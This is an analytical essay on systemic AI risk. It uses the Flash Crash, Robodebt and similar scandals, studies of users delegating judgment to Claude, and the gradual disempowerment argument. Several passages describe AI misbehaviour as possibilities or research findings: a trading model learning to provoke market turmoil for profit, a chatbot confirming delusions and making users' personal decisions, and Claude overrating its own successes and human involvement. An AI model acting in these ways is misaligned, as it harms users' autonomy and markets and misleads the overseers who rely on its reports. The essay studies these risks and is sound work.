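In the Nautilus article *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall argue that looking for a culprit is a mistake. They compare the market to a sandpile, where one ordinary grain can start an avalanche once the slope is steep enough. They also use Perrow's theory to argue that the market was complex because many firms' secret programs interacted, and tightly coupled because those programs acted quickly, relied on similar assumptions and often shut down for the same reasons.

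The sandpile comparison explains why an order that would usually be harmless could do so much damage, but it makes the trigger seem more arbitrary than it was. Waddell & Reed's earlier order was just as large and took more than five hours to execute, so how the company sold mattered. A better-designed program might have prevented this crash but left the market vulnerable to another.

Arbitrage between the markets spread the selling to the stock market, but it also gave Waddell & Reed access to buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, found suggestive evidence that arbitrage broke down just before the crash. Without it, the company depended on the few buyers left in Chicago.

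### Why a five-second pause helped

The exchange's safeguard paused trading when waiting orders threatened to move the E-mini price by more than 6 index points at once. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then held an auction to set a single reopening price from these orders. The pause briefly stopped the reselling and gave potential buyers time to decide that the price was too low.

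Waddell & Reed's program went on to sell its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly, so the return of buyers was more important than an end to the selling. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible reason for their return. Reports of some share trades had been arriving later and later, which made old prices look current. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label those trades as late. The pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not its only cause.

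There was no such market-wide pause in stock trading that afternoon. The rules then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index for a pause, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not have stopped trading. Regulators have since lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares now have price limits based on their average price over the previous five minutes, and trading in a share pauses if its price stays at a limit.

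These circuit breakers loosen the market's coupling by forcing a delay, but they can also create new interactions. On 24 August 2015, more than 1,200 trading pauses in individual shares and funds made it hard to value funds that held many of the paused shares. In January 2016, China abandoned a market-wide circuit breaker after four days of trading because investors had rushed to sell before it could halt trading.

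The accident at the American trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 was closer to what Perrow calls a component failure than the Flash Crash was, since an investigator could trace it to one faulty server. Knight's staff had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and old code there sent out a large number of unintended orders. Most of the financial damage fell on Knight itself, which lost almost $10 million a minute for 45 minutes and gave up its independence in a merger within a year.

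### AI in trading

Regulators' main worry about AI is that many firms will use similar models. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 5% chance of selling heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, about five will sell on a typical day, and the chance that 20 or more will sell is less than one in a million. If they all follow the same model, all 100 will sell on about one day in 20. Average selling is the same in both cases, but in the second case the market will sometimes have no buyers.

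The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It also said that a model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. Only the second scenario needs an agent-centred explanation, because similar models could cause a crash by all selling at once without any of them having that goal.

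In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a report on AI that drew attention to financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers that they might find hard to replace (FSB, 2025). Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that regulators were still at an early stage of tracking such risks, and that the board considered correlations between markets particularly difficult to monitor because of a lack of data. In a presentation a month later, Oezcan (2025), of the board's secretariat, described AI adoption as "not yet transformational" and said that existing rules already covered many of the weaknesses.

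Experiments have had mixed results. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve had language models repeat classic experiments on herd behaviour. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people did, though they could be led to follow the crowd when told to maximize profit. That year, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs learned to avoid competing with each other without communicating. Neither experiment shows how thousands of firms with different data and instructions would behave in a real panic.

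The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have argued that AI could shorten a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. The Flash Crash showed that simple programs can move prices that fast. AI could also speed up decisions that people still take hours to discuss, such as whether a bank should stop lending to another.

### What lasting damage would require

The losses of May 2010 mostly reversed because American companies were worth about as much at 3 p.m. as they had been an hour earlier, and investors with money recognized this and bought shares. The exchanges could also cancel trades made at the most extreme prices. In March 2020, by contrast, circuit breakers halted the US stock market on four days but did not reverse the fall, because the pandemic was a real threat to the economy.

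A crash can do lasting harm without bad news if it forces sales before prices recover. Suppose an investment fund owns $100 million of shares, $90 million of it bought with borrowed money. A 10% fall wipes out the fund's own money. If the lender's software immediately sells the shares, a recovery twenty minutes later doesn't help the fund. If enough funds fail this way, their lenders may fail too, and businesses that took no part in the trading can lose access to credit. This would require heavy borrowing, automatic forced sales and lenders too weak to absorb the losses.

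Even that would be a financial crisis, perhaps a very severe one, and societies have recovered from financial crises before. Anyone arguing that it would lead to mass death or permanent collapse would have to show how it could cut off food, power or government for so long that people could not restore them.

The pause also depended on conditions that other systems may lack. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so a single computer could stop it, and a five-second stop did almost no harm. Programs that ran an electricity grid together could get into a similar loop, but switching off the grid to stop them would cause a blackout.

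## Robodebt and automated government decisions

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used an inaccurate and unlawful calculation to claim debts from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients between July 2015 and November 2019. It ran for more than four years, although government lawyers had questioned its legality before it began and ministers could have stopped it at any time. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, an exchange's computer interrupted the selling within minutes. The software behind Robodebt did little more than divide and compare, so the case shows what can go wrong when an institution hands decisions to an automated process, even one simple enough for anyone to check by hand.

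### From annual pay to a false debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report these earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service then run by the Department of Human Services. Employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described how the department compared the two sets of figures and asked people to explain any difference online. If someone did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit the person had received.

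Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and lawfully receives A$500 a fortnight. In January she finds a job and stops claiming, and by the end of June she has earned A$26,000, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The software averages her pay over all 26 fortnights of the financial year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the months when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real rates were slightly different), she would appear to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. The 10% penalty that the department could add would bring her bill to A$6,435.

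Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same wage all year. It would also have cleared this woman if her employer had reported that she started in January, because the software would then have divided her pay by 13. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, and many recipients had irregular work.

### Who had to prove what

For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but had used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year. It could do so cheaply because recipients now had to investigate the mismatches themselves.

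Some people had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients had moved house and never saw the letter. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department still went ahead, and by late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. An unanswered letter is poor evidence that somebody was overpaid, but the department treated it as sufficient, so it could record more debt when people found it harder to reply.

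Few staff could correct the errors. The journalist Coade (2024) reports that the department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and that in 2016 it stopped having staff check the automated debt notices. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, objected that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", which a minister later quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Luke Baker, whose job was to review disputed decisions, recalled in InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) that files no longer contained an explanation of the debt and that staff got no training in reviewing averaged decisions. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff,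 but they could be of little help if they could not question the method.

### Savings that came before the evidence

In May 2015 the government announced that a package of welfare measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. For the first three financial years under review, officials expected A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 cases, or about A$1,270 per case. They made two doubtful assumptions: that a mismatch usually meant an overpayment, and that large sums could still be recovered from years in which staff had already examined the 20,000 most suspicious files.

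Once the savings were in the budget, the department needed a certain number of cases to deliver them. Karen Harfield, who managed customer compliance, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022). A false debt counts toward such a target just as a real one does. The woman's false debt of A$5,850 would have counted for more than four times as much as the average successful case.

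In September 2016, the department expanded the online system from a trial of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating the trials. It could have taken a few hundred debts at random and recalculated them from payslips.

### How the legal advice disappeared

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful because the law required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison asked them to develop the plan and work on the legal changes. By 3 March the Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. Robodebt's designers departed from the law at the start, unlike NASA's engineers, who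 had drifted away from the original standard over several years.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials as they prepared the proposal. Morrison told the Royal Commission that he had not been privy to the departments' discussions about the scheme's legality. The Royal Commission found that he had failed to ask why the legal problem had disappeared and had thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled. But *Operation Myrtleford* found that he had not acted corruptly.

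By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories about wrong debts, and there were reports of a young man's suicide. The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government departments, began an inquiry. Social Services produced a new legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court decision. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and claimed that the plan had since changed to meet it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme followed the law, and ministers cited the report against their critics for the next two years.

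The law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but the department left the advice in draft. The department's secretary said she did not learn of the advice until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

### Why individual victories did not stop the scheme

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because its members ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government could have challenged these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, but Human Services corrected only the individual cases and kept averaging other people's income. Because the tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, the next person with the same problem could not easily learn that someone had already won. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt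 Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important lower-level decisions, and that the government open its rules and algorithms to independent experts.

In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, brought cases in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, which might have ended her case without a ruling on averaging. But its lawyers had also suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Soon afterwards it settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration against the method.

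Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and in 2021 it paid another A$112 million to settle a class action. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the agreement in June 2026.

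About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. After the litigation funder receives A$35 million, payments would average about A$3,500. Most people who repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without further proof, or apply for more by documenting their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a false debt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

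### Dishonest officials or a bad system?

One could blame Robodebt on a few dishonest people. If Withnell had been honest with the officials preparing the proposal in 2015, Cabinet might have learned of the legal problem and rejected the scheme. A risk that one person's honesty might have removed is not purely structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

Dishonesty explains how Robodebt started better than it explains why the scheme continued for four years. The scheme outlasted several ministers and a change of department head, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four of the six people it investigated. Many others had doubts but let the scheme continue. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes a director, Jason Ryman, who in 2014 shared a colleague's concern about the lack of testing but felt too pressed for time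 to hold the proposal back. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* of its inquiry describes workplace cultures that discouraged openness and courage.

Robodebt was unlawful because of its rule, which staff had already applied by hand in 2015, not because it was automated. Automation made it practical to apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed many of the conversations in which an officer would have learned that someone had worked for only half the year.

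### Dutch childcare benefits

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having misused childcare benefits. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a whole year's support, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to select applications for checking. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that the officials who checked the selected applications were not told why they had been selected. The model only selected cases, and it was people applying a harsh reading of the law who turned small errors into ruinous debts. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019, so for years the outside check on the tax authority reinforced its mistake.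 Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the issue, and the government resigned in January 2021, though its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office from 1999. Bugs in it made money appear to be missing from local branches. The Post Office demanded that branch managers make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Branch managers could hardly obtain such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Their task was harder than that of Australians who could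 disprove an averaged debt with old payslips, because they had to find a fault in their accuser's software. In 2019, 555 claimants who had pooled their cases persuaded the High Court that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in May 2024, a few months after a television drama made the scandal famous.

### Scale and correction

Robodebt applied the same mistake to everyone whose income was irregular, whereas officers working separately would have made different mistakes, and a citizen who asked for a review might have got a better answer from another officer. Applying the same mistake so widely made the harm very large, but also easier to notice, because thousands of people had the same complaint within a few months. It was also easier to correct, because a single policy change ended the averaging for everyone. The government still had the records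 it needed for refunds, though refunds could not reverse the deaths.

Journalists exposed the errors in early 2017 but could not make ministers act. The court cases that ended the averaging depended on two recipients willing to sue and on lawyers outside the department. In May 2022, after the scheme had ended, voters elected a new government, which set up the Royal Commission. The Commission's documents helped victims obtain more compensation. Each of these corrections depended on people outside the automated process, but being outside it was not enough. The independent tribunal could not stop the scheme, and the Ombudsman gave the scheme a defence.

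Robodebt is good evidence that a simple automated process can harm people across a country for years while people inside the government know that something is wrong. It is much weaker evidence that such harm could be permanent, because Australia still had courts, newspapers and elections that the department did not control. A similar failure would be harder to reverse if those institutions lost their power over the government. Some researchers fear this could happen if AI made the state less dependent on its citizens.

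## How much judgment people now hand to AI systems

Most people who use AI hand over judgment in small steps, such as approving a command without reading it or copying out a personal message that an AI wrote, whereas Australian officials handed welfare decisions to software through a single policy. Researchers have recently begun to count these small steps, and they have found that people give AI more freedom as they get used to it. But they can rarely tell from their figures whether anyone still notices the AI's mistakes, so it is hard to know whether people are delegating sensibly or drifting into giving up their judgment.

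### Letting a coding agent run

The most detailed data come from Claude Code, an AI agent made by the company Anthropic that writes and runs software. By default, it asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on "auto-approve" to let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

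Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), and more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic thinks users move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This change may well be an improvement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

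More interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. Suppose a beginner's agent goes wrong in 50 turns out of 1,000, and the beginner stops it in 45 of them. Later, the same user sets harder tasks, and the agent goes wrong in 180 turns out of 1,000, of which the user stops 90. The interruption rate has doubled from 4.5% to 9%, but the share of errors the user catches has fallen from 90% to 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. Users made only about a third of the interruptions it analysed to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. They made others because the agent was too slow or they already had enough help.

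Experience may also not explain all of the difference between new and experienced users. To reach 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February, a new user would have needed about five sessions a day. People that enthusiastic may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models probably weren't the only cause. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users worked differently.

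Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from stepping in an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Good delegation would produce this pattern, but Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, so a mistake that neither Claude nor the user noticed could count as a success.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, so they were less involved where mistakes may be harder to spot. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement, although some companies may also have checked the work later, which Anthropic could not see.

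Amplifying, which tracks AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, offers a cruder measure. In its sample of established public projects, 54.5% of the agent-written changes that the projects accepted had no recorded human reviewer. The sample contained only 268 changes, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Amplifying is still checking its data, and the owner of a small project may read a change without recording a review.

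All these figures describe programming, where people can run the result and see whether it works. They also go out of date quickly, because stronger models have replaced the ones Anthropic studied. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that users average 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Supervising an agent is now a large part of many users' jobs.

### Handing over personal decisions

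Someone who asks an AI whether to leave a partner hands over more judgment than a programmer who lets an agent choose a file name. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

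| Potential distortion | How it arises | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI encourages a false belief | It confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user |
| Value judgment | The user lets the AI decide what is right | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance |
| Action | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | The user does so for many decisions in different parts of life |

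Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied complete messages with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying.

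The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and they had often acted on it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later felt that "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because people who regret following the advice may not return to tell the chatbot.

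But small classification errors could change these numbers a lot. Claude rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings in a validation test came within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard for such a rare category. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure for reality distortion. The reported rates could also be too low, because an initial filter missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe conversations.

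The evidence for a rising trend comes from a separate set of conversations on which users sent feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started sending feedback.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is the study's most worrying finding for a sociotechnical account, because companies use human ratings to train their models. A company that wants satisfied customers could make its chatbot more likely to take over their decisions without either the company or the chatbot having that aim. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that rates answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes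 rated the more disempowering answer higher.

### Did Polish doctors lose a skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to The Hospitalist, four Polish centres introduced such tools at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the tools arrived. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, in a sample of just over 1,400.

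If about half of those procedures came from each period, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

It is also uncertain whether AI caused the change. Random assignment made the patients examined with and without AI comparable after the tools arrived, but it did not make the periods before and after comparable. Patients may have been at lower risk in the second period, or doctors may have been busier, and the pandemic could have affected both. Every centre adopted AI, so there was no comparison group of doctors working without it.

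The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, because they had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. This pattern could mean that even very skilled doctors can lose skill, or only that some centres had an unusually good few months before the change and then returned to normal.

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, described the study as the first real-world data that might indicate deskilling from AI in colonoscopy. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. Automation bias cannot directly explain the drop, because these procedures had no AI output to rely on. However, doctors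 who were used to waiting for a mark on the screen might have searched less carefully without it. If so, they would still have the skill, and a reminder might restore their performance faster than retraining.

In a randomized experiment from January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group scored an average of 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. Because the engineers were assigned at random, this is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but it does not show that experts lose skills they already have. A similar test for colonoscopy would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres first and keep measuring unaided detection at all centres.

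### Where people remain involved

AI companies have probably gone further than anyone in handing work to AI, but by their own figures people are still heavily involved. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, with human engineers reviewing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute in October 2026. It also found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole.

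These numbers are compatible because an AI can write nearly all of a change while an engineer decides what it should do. Google's engineers seem to have handed over writing code much faster than deciding what it should do. But an engineer who rejects two designs and rewrites the third counts toward the 88%, and an engineer who types a single sentence of instructions might count too.

Outside the leading companies, reliance on AI seems to have been lower. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes the software company Sonar's survey of 1,149 professionals who write code or manage people who do. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. These estimates depend on memory and on what each person considers significant assistance.

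In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Outsiders have trouble checking such statements. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organization METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

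People can also be involved in an AI system while having very little authority over it. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that systems sold as autonomous typically depend on the hidden work of data annotators, content moderators and junior operators. Their opinion piece does not measure how common this is. But a statistic on human involvement could count these workers even if they have no power to change or stop the system they correct.

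### How to tell delegation from drift

Delegation is reasonable when someone decides what to hand over, can find out how well the AI is doing and can take the work back. Drift happens when people hand over a little more at a time and nobody checks whether the last two conditions still hold. Imagine two hospitals where AI alone reads 60% of the X-rays. One tested the system, chose which X-rays it could handle and has radiologists recheck a random sample every week. At the other, busy radiologists gradually stopped opening the images the AI had marked as normal. A survey of AI use would not show this difference, because both hospitals would get the same score.

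A hospital or software company could plant errors to find out whether its staff still catch them. Airports do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. If reviewers used to catch 90% of planted errors and now catch 80%, planting about 200 errors in each period would usually be enough to detect the change. The test should include the kinds of errors AI makes, since a reviewer who spots typing mistakes may still miss a plausible but wrong calculation.

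It would also be useful to measure whether people ever take permissions away. Someone who delegates sensibly should give an agent less freedom after a serious mistake, and less where an action is hard to undo. If permissions only grow, that looks more like NASA repeatedly loosening its limits on O-ring damage. Anthropic could probably check this with existing data by looking at whether users turn off auto-approve after an agent has done damage.

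Anthropic advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, and suggests focusing on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells such an agent and benefits from rules that let it run freely, but the advice is sensible because people who must approve every action tend to stop checking carefully. The advice would be more convincing with evidence that users who stop approving each step catch at least as many serious errors as before.

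An organization can learn whether people could take the work back only by having them try. It could switch off the AI on randomly chosen days and record how much slower or worse the work becomes, and how long people need to recover. Staff also need the authority to change the method, which Robodebt's temporary workers lacked. A poor result would not always be concerning. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered. That is true of one traveller with a working receiver, but if a whole profession loses a skill, nobody is left to teach it or to notice when the machine is wrong. The gradual disempowerment scenario extends this worry to the economy, culture and the state.

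## The gradual disempowerment scenario

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. This could happen without any breakdown, while shops stay stocked, elections take place, and each AI system does roughly what its owner asked. They are arguing for an existential conclusion, which the reactor accident, the Flash Crash and Robodebt could not support.

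### The argument in six claims

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions need human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over this work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
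4. Where an institution already rewards something that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a failure to serve people in one can spread to the rest.
6. If many institutions drift away from human interests together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

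The least familiar part of the argument is that institutions serve people because they need people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want to earn a living, whether or not they care about the customer. The customer can pay for it because he or she also does work that somebody needs. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the influence people have from being needed because we have never seen a society without it.

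### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them their influence as customers. Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI might be able to do those other tasks too.

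Companies have strong reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and each copy can run all night. A firm that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that does not. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire. Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people working without AI lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants, and the teams' work may already reflect human values less well.

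The argument about culture concerns which ideas survive. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideologies that ruined their followers tended to die out. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. But journalists and users spread those stories because they found them entertaining, so the example shows people and machines spreading an idea together and falls well short of showing a culture that could do without people.

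States need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve as police and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect as oil income, and automated police and weapons would not refuse orders out of sympathy.

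### One loop through all three

Suppose the insurance companies in one country replace most of their claims staff with AI. Their profits rise, and they spend some of the money on advertisements that present human reviewers as slow and biased. After a few years most voters agree, and parliament repeals a rule requiring a person to review every rejected claim. Other industries get similar rules repealed, and many more people lose their jobs. The government taxes the companies and pays benefits to the unemployed.

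The government now depends on the companies for revenue, and citizens depend on the government for income. When citizens ask for human reviewers again, they have little to bargain with. A strike would hardly affect the insurers, and ministers do not want to upset the companies that fund the budget. The insurers automate their remaining departments, which leaves them even more money for the next campaign.

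Paying benefits was a sensible response to unemployment, but it made people's welfare depend more on the state's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden" and use it to answer the objection that a healthy institution could correct an unhealthy one, as when a government regulates a market. They also point out that influence between institutions can run in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes.

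### Why aligned AI might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives are enough to disempower people even if no AI system seeks power, as in the insurance example. They argue that some of these incentives already exist, since AI companies lobby against regulation to protect future profits and governments compete to develop AI for economic and military advantage. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be sufficient, because each system could follow its instructions while society as a whole moved away from what people want.

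This conclusion depends on whose intentions the AI serves. An insurer's AI that faithfully serves the insurer is aligned in the usual sense, and it will write an effective campaign against human reviewers. An AI that served the long-term interests of everyone affected might refuse, or at least warn the public. Kulveit and colleagues' claim is convincing for the first kind of alignment, which companies have most reason to pay for, but much weaker for the second.

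### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Kasirzadeh uses a "perfect storm" set in 2040 to illustrate accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms end in collapse. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Governments watch their citizens closely, and criminals break into homes through internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors.

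Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. Riots follow, and people who no longer trust official information do not cooperate with efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

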